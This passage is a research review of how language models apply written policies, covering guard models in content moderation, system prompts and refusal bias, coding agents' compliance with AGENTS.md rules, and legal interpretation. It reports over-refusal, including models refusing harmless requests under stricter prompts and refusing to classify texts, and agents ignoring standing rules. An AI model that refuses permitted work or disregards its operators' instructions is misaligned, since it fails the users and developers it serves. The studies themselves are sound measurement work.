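Larger models can also have trouble using the details of a policy. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models change their verdict when the policy asks a different question about the same text. They wrote three short policies:

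- Under the appearance policy, content is unsafe if violent, sexual or otherwise sensitive expressions are explicit, severe, repeated or dominant.
- Under the intention policy, it is unsafe if the author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- Under the demonstration policy, it is unsafe if it contains practical instructions or details that someone could imitate. A request for instructions is safe.

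Someone who asks a chatbot how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intention policy but not the demonstration policy. Llama-3.1-70B classified the request as "unsafe" under both policies.

The researchers needed a separate label for each policy, which existing datasets do not provide. GPT-4.1, which was not shown the three policies, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how far the author supports the act described and how far the text is organised as steps. Fixed formulas then converted the scores into labels, a method the researchers call DECO. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the label for 82% of the texts on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration.

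Four models applied each policy in a separate prompt at temperature zero. The most useful results are for texts that are unsafe under one policy and safe under another. A model gets credit for such a text only if both verdicts are right. Guessing each verdict at random would score 25%, and always giving the same verdict under both policies would score zero. The table shows the scores for texts whose intention and demonstration labels differ.

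| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 25% | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| X-Sensitive (social media posts) | 34% | 39% | 22% | 29% |
| OpenAI Moderation (mixed texts) | 47% | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| Toxic-Chat (chatbot conversations) | 7% | 17% | 6% | 15% |

The models follow their policy at least partly. On X-Sensitive, Gemini scored 84% and GPT-5.2 scored 81% on texts where the appearance and demonstration labels differed. The models mainly struggled to separate harmful intentions from usable instructions, perhaps because the two often occur together in their training texts.

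Errors in the labels probably explain only a small part of the low scores. The human check deliberately included many texts whose intention and demonstration labels differ. Agreement was 84% and 98% for the two labels, so at most about 18% of the checked texts could have an error in either one.

A more serious problem is that the paper's results are inconsistent. Its Toxic-Chat figures for Gemini are possible only if the appearance and demonstration labels differ on more than 80% of texts, but its figures for Qwen require the same labels to differ on fewer than 65%. Either one of the tables contains an error or the models' scores cover different sets of texts. Scores for separating intention from demonstration are low in every dataset, so the general weakness is probably real, but the very low Toxic-Chat figures deserve less confidence.

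### An exemption for reclaimed slurs

Platforms often amend a policy by adding an exemption. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied an exemption for reclaimed slurs. It matters to the people a hate-speech policy is meant to protect, because some of them use slurs for their own group to express pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming the word. The researchers used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that its author belonged to the community. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

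General models such as GPT-4o labelled the posts under two prompts. One asked for a label and a reason, and the other also defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became some of the most characteristic words in the models' explanations. With the definitions, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed with the annotators more often, while Llama 3 and WildChat, an older open model, agreed less often.

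This conclusion is hard to test because changes in vocabulary and changes in verdicts have no common scale. The second prompt, unlike the first, also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that assumption and not from the definitions.

The result for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, is more informative because only its policy text changed. ShieldGemma returns the probability that a post violates its policy. Chance and Chang amended its hate-speech policy to exempt reclaimed slurs. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as it should. It also fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts, which the exemption does not cover. For the n-word, one of the slurs, it fell almost equally, by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory posts.

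ShieldGemma's F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. A guard model can raise this score just by becoming more lenient. If it called every post reclaimed, it would find all the reclaimed posts and be right 59% of the time, for an F1 of 0.74 (2 × 0.59 ÷ 1.59).

Some leniency towards derogatory posts may be reasonable, because a guard isn't told who wrote a post and the annotators often disagreed. Once the policy exempts reclaimed language, a guard should give a lower probability of a violation when it is unclear how the author meant the word. A fair test of the exemption would therefore need a separate set of clear cases, where adding the exemption should barely change a good guard's probability for a post that is plainly an attack.

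Chance and Chang could not test the exemption on two other guards, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, because the developers had fixed the guards' categories in training. WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts. Its developers designed it mainly for requests to chatbots, so this result is a reason for caution about reusing it on social media, but it doesn't show how well WildGuard works for its intended use.

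### Adding detail to a platform's policy

A low flip rate does not always mean that a policy change had little effect. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models the policy of the social network Bluesky at four levels of detail. The shortest version was 242 words long and contained only definitions of the labels. The longest was about 3,000 words long and also included the principles behind the policy and detailed enforcement rules. The researchers had labelled 4,000 posts by hand.

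When the policy's level of detail changed, 95–96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same. Yet models flagged roughly half as many of 1,000 randomly chosen posts under the detailed rules as under the short ones. Both results are possible because violations are rare. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under the short policy and 40 of the same posts under the long one, only 4% of its verdicts have changed. An equivalent rewording that changed 4% of verdicts from allowed to flagged could double a platform's removals. The 5-point threshold that Weng and colleagues set for safety judges would therefore be too loose for a moderator that sees mostly harmless posts.

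The detailed rules also brought the models closer to the human labels, as added facts and examples did at Spotify. Here, the models made good use of the policy's content. But only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were violations, so the measured gains in F1 are imprecise.

### Rules that depend on one another

Long policies contain many rules that change the effect of other rules, as exemptions do. SafePyramid tests whether models can follow these connections. The benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne (a different team from the one behind DECO), contains 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies. The first policy averages 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and extra conditions and averages 29 rules. The third uses invented terms and averages 33.

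In one conversation, a company founder asks how to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time, and the chatbot outlines the steps. Rule 17 of the first policy forbids this, so a guard should report rule 17. In the second policy, rule 18 waives rule 17 if the user mentions children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk, but rule 18 then requires the chatbot to describe a way to obtain parents' consent. The chatbot didn't do that, so a guard should now report rule 18 instead of rule 17, even though the conversation and the text of rule 17 haven't changed.

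The table shows how often models identified exactly the right set of broken rules. The models applied either the whole policy at once or one rule at a time, with any related exceptions and conditions already attached to that rule.

| Model | Input | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
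| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

gpt-oss-safeguard showed the largest difference. It scored 2.0% when it had to find the exceptions in a list of about 29 rules, and 42.3% when each exception was next to the rule it affected. The model could evidently apply many of the exceptions but had trouble connecting them to the right rules. Judging one rule at a time also simplifies the answer, but this probably explains little of the gain, since it added only 8 points when the rules were independent.

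The position of an exception could therefore greatly affect the decisions of this kind of guard, even when lawyers would say it makes no difference. The researchers did not test this directly. For GPT-5.5, bringing related rules together produced a smaller gain of 16 points.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why models failed. When a policy had exceptions, models often reacted to a phrase that resembled an exception's condition and missed other details that ruled the exception out. With independent rules, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only mentioned or denied it. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high hardly changed a less strict version of the score for independent rules, but increased it by 5.5 points for policies with exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points for those with invented terms.

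A single mistake makes the whole set count as wrong, so these percentages are very sensitive to errors in the answer key. If 2% of the labels in a 29-rule policy were wrong, a perfect guard would match the full set only about 56% of the time. AI models wrote and labelled the material, and experts agreed with the labels in over 90% of the sample they reviewed. Nobody has measured trained people's performance on the same task. The third policy also contains more rules than the second, so the drop between them does not measure the effect of wording alone.

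### Whether specialised training helps

Li and colleagues conclude from DynaGuard's results that training the model to apply policies "eroded" its ability to reason about them. To establish this, they would need to compare DynaGuard with the model it started from, but they compared an 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard with general models half its size. The results were mixed. DynaGuard was more consistent under shuffling than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, and was still slightly more accurate even after its own accuracy fell.

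There is better evidence that DynaGuard learned to depend on features of its training data. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 71.8% on the original DynaBench, which its developers had used for training, while Qwen3-4B scored 56.9%. Li and colleagues then shuffled the rules in half of the cases and removed the relevant rules from 30% of the unsafe ones. DynaGuard fell to 59.5%, and Qwen3-4B rose to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B probably rose because it tends to answer "safe", which became the right answer more often. DynaGuard's fall is a more serious problem because the guard is meant to follow whatever rules it receives.

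Two studies compare guards with general models from the same family. On Majumdar and colleagues' random posts, a version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the model it was built on, and supplying the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. In the study of reclaimed slurs, ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, LlamaGuard 3 was only 0.01 ahead of Llama 3, and WildGuard did worse than WildChat. In OpenAI's own test, however, extra training on policies raised gpt-oss-safeguard well above the ordinary gpt-oss models.

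The type of training may explain much of this. Llama Guard and WildGuard were trained on fixed lists of harms, which did little to teach them to read a new policy. Training on many different policies should help, but DynaGuard's results suggest that the policies also need to vary in order and in which rules they include. Li and colleagues trained their own guard on lists that varied in these ways, and its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points between the original and modified versions of DynaBench, compared with 12.3 for DynaGuard. Because their guard was trained on the kind of variation that the test introduced, this result does not show how it would handle a paraphrase.

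## Experiments on models that must follow the rules themselves

When chatbots and agents apply a policy to their own behaviour, they decide whether to refuse a request or follow a rule. Most experiments on these models change what the instructions ask for or where they appear, and few reword a rule while keeping its meaning.

### How system prompts shift refusals

A chatbot that refuses more harmful requests under a new system prompt may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these explanations with two measures. Discriminability, written *d*′, measures how well a model's refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, *c*, measures the model's bias against refusing, so a lower value means more refusals of both kinds of request.

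*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. This table uses invented figures:

| System prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
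|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Stricter | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| More discerning | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

Both new prompts catch more harmful requests. The stricter one also refuses about twice as many harmless requests, so *d*′ stays the same.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts, three for each combination of eight priorities (such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification) and three levels of detail. Ten open-weight models each responded to 850 requests, 600 of them harmful, under every prompt.

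The prompts mainly moved the criterion. It averaged 0.30 when the prompt put refusing first and 0.55 when the prompt put answering first, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. A model with the study's average *d*′ of about 2.37 would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones at the first criterion, and 74% and 4% at the second. As the prompts became more detailed, the criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, but *d*′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

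The choice of priority had a small effect on *d*′, and some of that effect may come from the scoring. If a model responds to a harmful request by asking what the user wants to do with the information, the study counts this as a failure to refuse. Prompts that told models to clarify or to look for evidence encourage such questions, and they had a significantly lower *d*′ than prompts that told models to answer.

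The evidence on the most capable models is limited. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the study. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified all the responses, and a human reader agreed with the final labels on 69% of a sample of 105. Most disagreements were about responses that offered a safe alternative. The labels for refusals were more reliable. Of the 21 responses the reader labelled as refusals, 18 had the same final label. The pattern also held when Gupta and Tanwisuth analysed only the ten open-weight models.

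### Which of these prompts differ in meaning

Most of the 72 prompts differ in meaning, not just wording. A prompt that puts refusing first sets a different policy from one that puts answering first, so the model should refuse at different rates under the two. The policy also changes with the level of detail. The vague prompts only name a priority, the explicit ones add conditions for applying it, and the most detailed ones also give instructions for other cases. For example, the most detailed refusal prompts tell the model to summarise or translate harmful content if doing so would not enable harm.

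Only the three versions within each condition are nearly equivalent, but they still differ. One explicit refusal prompt covers "harmful, illegal, or abusive actions", while another covers whatever is "clearly disallowed". A request for help with a harmless but illegal act falls under the first wording but perhaps not the second. Gupta and Tanwisuth combined the three versions in their analysis and say they were not testing consistency across equivalent prompts.

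The study is therefore closer to a test of threshold shifts, which the models mostly passed. It also gives a reason to edit policies carefully, because an edit that accidentally makes a policy stricter would probably make a chatbot refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The version numbers and review dates that seemed to make Weng and colleagues' judges stricter may have worked in a similar way.

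### False refusals when the task is reworded

A model can also fail as an enforcer by refusing to give a verdict. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often 16 open-weight models refused to classify texts when asked to judge whether they were offensive, how polite they were, or whether one sentence followed from another. The prompts asked how a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender man, would answer. A program counted replies that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals.

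The researchers used nine versions of each prompt, combining three phrasings with three answer formats. One format was open, one told the model to answer only with the label, and one added that it had to choose one of the options. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the kind of person and the prompt. This ranking depends partly on which models the researchers chose. Llama 2 13B refused to classify 87% of texts for offensiveness and Qwen 2.5 32B refused none, so no rewording could have had a comparable effect.

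The published regression results show that wording still mattered. The prompts asked whether a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim person, would call a text offensive or not. When the prompt left the answer format open, changing "Given a text, would a Muslim person classify it as" to "A Muslim person would label this text as", with the same options, cut the odds of a refusal by about 80%. When the prompt said to answer only with the label, the largest difference between phrasings was about 40%.

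The answer format had a larger effect on some models. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts that left the format open, and Gemma 2 9B refused 40%. Their overall averages imply that they refused fewer than 1% of the prompts that required a label. The two Llama 2 models apparently refused more often when they had to answer with only a label.

Demanding a label changes what the prompt asks for, so it isn't an equivalent rewording. But it leaves the standard for offensiveness unchanged, and a platform could easily make this edit without expecting it to affect which texts get a verdict. Newer models may refuse less often, since Llama 3.2 3B and both Qwen 2.5 models refused at most 0.2% of the offensiveness prompts.

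### "Should" and "should not"

Many policies can state the same rule as a requirement or a prohibition, so it matters whether models handle negation well. Elkins and Chun audited this twice in 2026, both times using 14 moral dilemmas in four framings. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and has a chance to rob a store. The model reads either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and must agree or disagree. The audits count disagreement with the negative statement as endorsing the robbery.

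Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*. Small open models endorsed the action 29% of the time under "should" and 80% under "should not". For American commercial models the figures were 25% and 40%, and for Chinese ones 31% and 27%. The audit's main index, the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four framings, averaged 0.52. The index measures more than the effect of negation, because two of the framings also mention the goal and add a condition, as in a statement that the repairman should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store.

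Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, repeated the exercise with 16 models and had people read 198 of the responses. The small open models' endorsement of the action rose from 24% under "should" to 77% under "should not", which means they disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements of either kind. They may have tended to disagree with any statement. The readers found that 38% of the responses counted as endorsements were not endorsements, and that the reasoning in most of these opposed the action. By the readers' judgement, support across all the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", so negation did not increase support for the action.

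The 16-model audit also says that it measures moral stance, not compliance with instructions, and it describes the idea that the instability extends to compliance as an untested hypothesis. The 23-model audit asks its questions the same way. The two audits share their design and many of their models, so they are not independent evidence. Neither shows that an agent is likely to misread a prohibition in its system prompt.

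### One rule in four phrasings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents comply with standing instructions. Programmers often put these instructions in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The researchers took 86 programming tasks from ten software projects that already had such a file and added one rule as the last line of each file. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of each Python function that the agent added or modified.

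The researchers wrote the rule in four styles and tested each with four combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, while gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next ran in qwen-code. Each combination attempted every task three times under each style, for a total of 4,128 sessions. A session counted as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment. They excluded sessions in which the agent didn't add or modify any functions.

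| Style | Distinctive wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | "every Python function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Instruction with a reason | the same, plus "because our code-audit system uses this marker" | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional | "If you add or modify a Python function" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
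| Prohibition | "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The four sentences impose the same obligation. The reason adds information but doesn't change which functions need the comment. Yet compliance ranged from 64.2% to 78.0% for Opus 5 and from 17.3% to 71.6% for Sonnet 5. Rewording the direct instruction as a prohibition must have changed the outcome of at least 54% of Sonnet 5's sessions. This is far more than the share of verdicts that any equivalent rewording changed in Weng and colleagues' safety judges.

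Opus 5 complied significantly less with the conditional rule than with the direct instruction, with or without a reason. The other differences between styles could be due to chance. For Sonnet 5, all the differences between styles were significant. Adding a reason lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points but raised gpt-oss-120b's by 14, so the best wording for one agent may be a poor one for another. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed the rule, so the experiment could not detect an effect of style on its compliance.

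Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition. But an instruction about "every Python function you add or modify" requires the same judgement.

### One sentence per style and a trivial rule

The researchers used only one sentence for each style, so the differences may come from particular words. Both versions of the direct instruction contain the word "every", while the conditional rule and the prohibition refer to "a Python function". The word "every" might prompt an agent to check all of its functions, which could explain at least some of the gap between styles, because a session passed only if all of them had the comment. To rule this out, researchers would need to test several sentences per style, including a conditional rule that contains "every", such as "Whenever you add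 or modify functions, add the comment to every one of them."

The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies small differences. Suppose a session involves five functions and the agent treats each one independently. If it adds the comment 94% of the time, about 73% of sessions pass, but if it adds it 70% of the time, about 17% pass. These pass rates are close to Sonnet 5's results for the direct instruction and the prohibition. The number of functions is invented, and an agent that forgets the rule once is probably more likely to forget it again, so the true gap per function could be larger.

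The rule is trivial. Omitting the comment does not break the program or harm anyone, and an agent could reasonably see the comment as clutter. Compliance with more important rules might depend less on phrasing. For example, an agent that already avoids publishing passwords will probably keep avoiding it however a policy phrases the ban. But compliance could be more fragile if following a serious rule meant failing the user's task.

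*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) includes rules with higher stakes. In one scenario, a company requires two signatures before a payment, the payment tool shows that one is missing, and the user has no authority to waive the requirement. Another version has no rule and permits the payment, so an agent that refused all payments would fail it. Rewording rules like these would show much better how phrasing affects an agent whose actions have consequences.

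Ordinary writing tasks provide broader evidence on phrasing. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a benchmark by Dong and colleagues that presents each task in several close variants and gives credit only if a model succeeds on all of them. Scores were up to 61.8% lower than under the usual scoring, and 18.3% lower for GPT-5, the most robust model. Some variants restructure a constraint or add a distraction, so paraphrasing alone does not explain the drop. Requiring success on every variant also penalises a model for ordinary variation between runs.

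### The position of a rule in a file

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, had earlier used almost the same rule to study position. He ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, it added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so any use of the comment was a response to the rule.

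Earlier research had found that models use information best when it is near the beginning or end of a long text. McMillan placed the rule at five positions in a 250-line file and ran 50 sessions for each. From the top position to the bottom, the share of functions with the comment was 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8%. The share did not dip in the middle, and the differences were not statistically significant.

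He concludes that the study rules out effects larger than about 6 percentage points, but this is too strong. The observed gap between top and bottom was 5.9 points, and the margin of error for comparing two positions is about 6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. His simulations suggest that the study would probably have detected a shift of 10 points, but a gap of 5 or 6 points remains possible.

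File structure made no significant difference either. Compliance was 67.7% with one file, 68.2% with a second file of project information, and 61.7% when some folders also had their own instruction files. Compliance was also similar for files of 25 to 500 lines. McMillan then added a contradictory instruction in another file, which banned such comments inside functions. Compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. A separate Bayesian analysis also supported the findings that length and contradiction had little effect, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence on position and structure.

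The type of task and the point in the session mattered more. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page but 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also tended to fall during a session, by an average of 5.6% for each additional function.

The rule's position in the file made a difference of 6 points in McMillan's study, which did not vary the phrasing. In Tsuchida and colleagues' study, phrasing made a difference of 14 points for Opus 5 and 54 for Sonnet 5. This suggests that the phrasing of such a rule matters more than its position, although the two studies used different models and McMillan scored individual functions instead of whole sessions.

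### Order and placement in other experiments

Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) also found little effect of order. She gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve compatible constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and shuffled the constraints in each prompt. The correlation between a constraint's position and its pass rate averaged 0.029 in absolute value. A correlation of that size explains less than 0.1% of the variance.

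Almost any influence on a pass-or-fail result explains little of the variance, so the effect of order may be larger than that sounds. About 43% of checks passed. If the pass rate rose or fell steadily through a list of five to twelve constraints, a correlation of 0.029 would mean a gap of about 4 or 5 percentage points between the first constraint and the last. The real gap may be smaller, because the correlations were averaged without their signs, and chance alone makes such an average greater than zero. A correlation would also miss a dip in the middle of the list. The number of constraints mattered much more than their order, since the average pass rate fell from about 71% with one constraint to 41% with eight.

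Other studies did find effects of order. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, gave five models up to 20 requirements for texts such as marketing emails. Some models complied more often with requirements near the beginning (a primacy effect) and others with those near the end (a recency effect). Part of the primacy effect may come from how the researchers measured compliance. They averaged the results for each position over every list long enough to include it, so the figures for later positions come only from longer lists, which are probably harder to satisfy. This cannot explain the recency effect.

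Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text, and found that its success with a rule depended on the rule's place in the list. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions and reported that the model reliably favoured what came first, but the strength of this preference varied at least fivefold.

Moving a whole set of rules from the system prompt to the user's message can also change how well a model follows them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with the same 160 rules in each position. The move raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for one Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

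The largest measured effect comes from translation. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested nine models on a rule for translating a word, where the rule conflicted with what they had learned about the word. The models applied the rule 75.5% of the time when two copies were together between the task and the sentence, and 86.6% of the time when one copy came before the task and the other after the sentence. Separating the copies this way improved all nine models. Repeating the rule up to five times between the task and the sentence did not help.

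*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which an agent's instructions began by telling it to read a file. The agent timed out when it had no file tools. The developers added a correction below that instruction, but two of four failing cases still timed out. All four worked after the developers moved the correction to the top and reworded it to say more clearly which instruction took precedence, so the change in position may not have been what fixed the problem.

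| Study | What moved | Number of rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan | One rule within a 250-line file | One measured, among other instructions | 61.8–67.7%, no significant effect |
| Vasileva | The order of compatible constraints | 1–12 | Average correlation of 0.029 |
| Purpura and colleagues | The order of requirements | 1–20 | Primacy or recency, depending on the model |
| Kutomanov | A rule's place in a list of word replacements | Varied | Success depended on place in the list |
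| *Prompt Design at Scale* | All the rules, between system prompt and user's message | 160 | From +6.6 to −8.7 points, depending on the model |
| *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* | Two copies of a rule around a sentence | One | 75.5% to 86.6% |

### How far the designs explain the disagreement

These studies disagree less than they seem to. McMillan's and Vasileva's results do not rule out an effect of 4 or 5 points, and some of the effects in *Prompt Design at Scale* are not much larger. A study with 160 rules and many responses can detect a difference that would be too small to distinguish from noise in 50 coding sessions.

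The number of rules probably matters too. Kutomanov describes an earlier experiment in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a report. With few words, errors were about equally common at the beginning and end of the list. With 150 to 200, models missed later words noticeably more often. With still more, they missed words throughout the list, and the difference shrank again. Vasileva's lists of at most twelve constraints would fall in the range where order matters least. However, Kutomanov also describes an experiment that found clear effects of order with only 3 to 20 required words, so the number of rules cannot be the whole explanation.

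In that experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 more often included words from early in the list, while the smaller Llama 2 and Llama 3 models more often included later ones. An average across such models could show no effect of position even if the effect were strong in each model. Advice to put the most important rule first, or last, may therefore be wrong for a particular model.

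Conflict between instructions may explain why placement mattered so much in translation. A model that has learned one meaning for a word is hard to switch to another, and a well-placed rule could be enough to do it. Moving the copies had an even larger effect when the prompt also told the models to ignore the rule, raising its use from 61.9% to 77.8%. But McMillan's contradictory instruction had no effect when the rule was in the middle or at the bottom of the file. That instruction was in a separate file and concerned comments in general, while the rule named an exact comment for a stated purpose. The agent may have treated the rule as an exception to the contradictory instruction.

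Distance may be another reason. The translation study moved a copy of the rule from before the sentence to after it, just before the model began its answer. In McMillan's study, the agent read the whole file at the start and then worked through code and tool results for some time. Moving a rule by 250 lines changes little if thousands of words separate the file from the function the agent is writing. This explanation would fit his finding that compliance tended to fall as the session went on. It would also fit a result Kutomanov cites from long conversations, where repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22 points. No experiment here varies distance, conflict and the number of rules together, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

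These averages could also hide changes in individual outcomes, as accuracy did when shuffling the rules changed a guard model's verdicts. To measure a flip rate for agents, researchers would have to run each task repeatedly at each position, because Claude Code does not let them fix the random seed and an agent may write different functions each time.

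## Legal texts: rewording tests with models and with people

Courts also apply written rules to individual cases, and a few American judges now ask language models what those rules mean. US judges often give a disputed term its "ordinary meaning", the way an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In two recent cases, judges considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" and whether threatening someone with a gun counts as "physically restraining" them. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom put the second phrase to three models, ten times each. The answers varied in their details, but Newsom found that they shared a "common core", the idea that restraint requires tangible force.

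Newsom repeated the same question word for word, so the exercise measured how much the answers varied from run to run. It could not show whether a reworded question would have produced the same common core.

### Nine versions of one question

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested rewording on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. Each scenario gives a clause and a loss, and the model decides whether the clause covers the loss. The researchers asked this question in nine ways without changing the clause or the loss. They tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, most of them small. They took as the verdict whichever answer the model rated more probable as its first word, so the models could not reason before answering.

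The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of verdicts that differed from the one the same model gave under most of the nine versions.

| Version of the question | Verdicts against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered: yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered: no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
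| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |

Fifteen models each judged 138 scenarios, and the verdict was the same under all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario combinations. Without the four most disruptive versions, the verdict was still the same in only a third of combinations.

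Some of this inconsistency comes from models that ignored the case. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks option A would give verdicts that split five to four on every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in four versions and "not covered" in three, and option A means each once. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, and it answered "covered" every time under the simplest version. That model is useless as an interpreter, but we can learn little from it about how a competent one responds to rewording.

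GPT-4 was more consistent, giving the same verdict under at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the scenarios. But the published counts imply that it would give different verdicts under two randomly chosen versions on about 31% of scenarios.

Some forms of the question are also hard for people. Many listeners would take the answer "no" to "Is John not covered?" to mean that John isn't covered, but the study counts it as "covered". The human judgments used for comparison were answers to only one form of the question, so the study can't show how consistent people would have been across all nine.

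The insurance clause never changed. In a moderation system, the equivalent edit would replace "Does this post break the policy?" with "Is this post allowed?" without changing the policy. These results are a reason to retest an enforcer after such an edit, especially if it returns a label without reasoning.

### Agreement with ordinary readers

The human judgments came from *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 30 answers per scenario from more than 1,300 people. Purushothama and colleagues checked whether a model gave "covered" a higher probability when more people had chosen that answer. The best result came from GPT-4 under the simplest version of the question, where its probabilities explained 60% of the variance in the human answers. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 52%, and no other model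 exceeded 50% under any version.

In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought it covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios when the cut-off was chosen using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in six too high for a tool that judges might rely on.

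Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* draws a more favourable conclusion from similar figures. In decided US cases, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions, or 83% where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez found that it did as well by this measure as human judges who relied on dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation. The two papers mainly disagree about the standard a model should meet. Matching judges may be enough for a tool that gives a judge a second opinion, but a tool that replaces the judge also needs to be stable. Martínez's comparison does not test stability.

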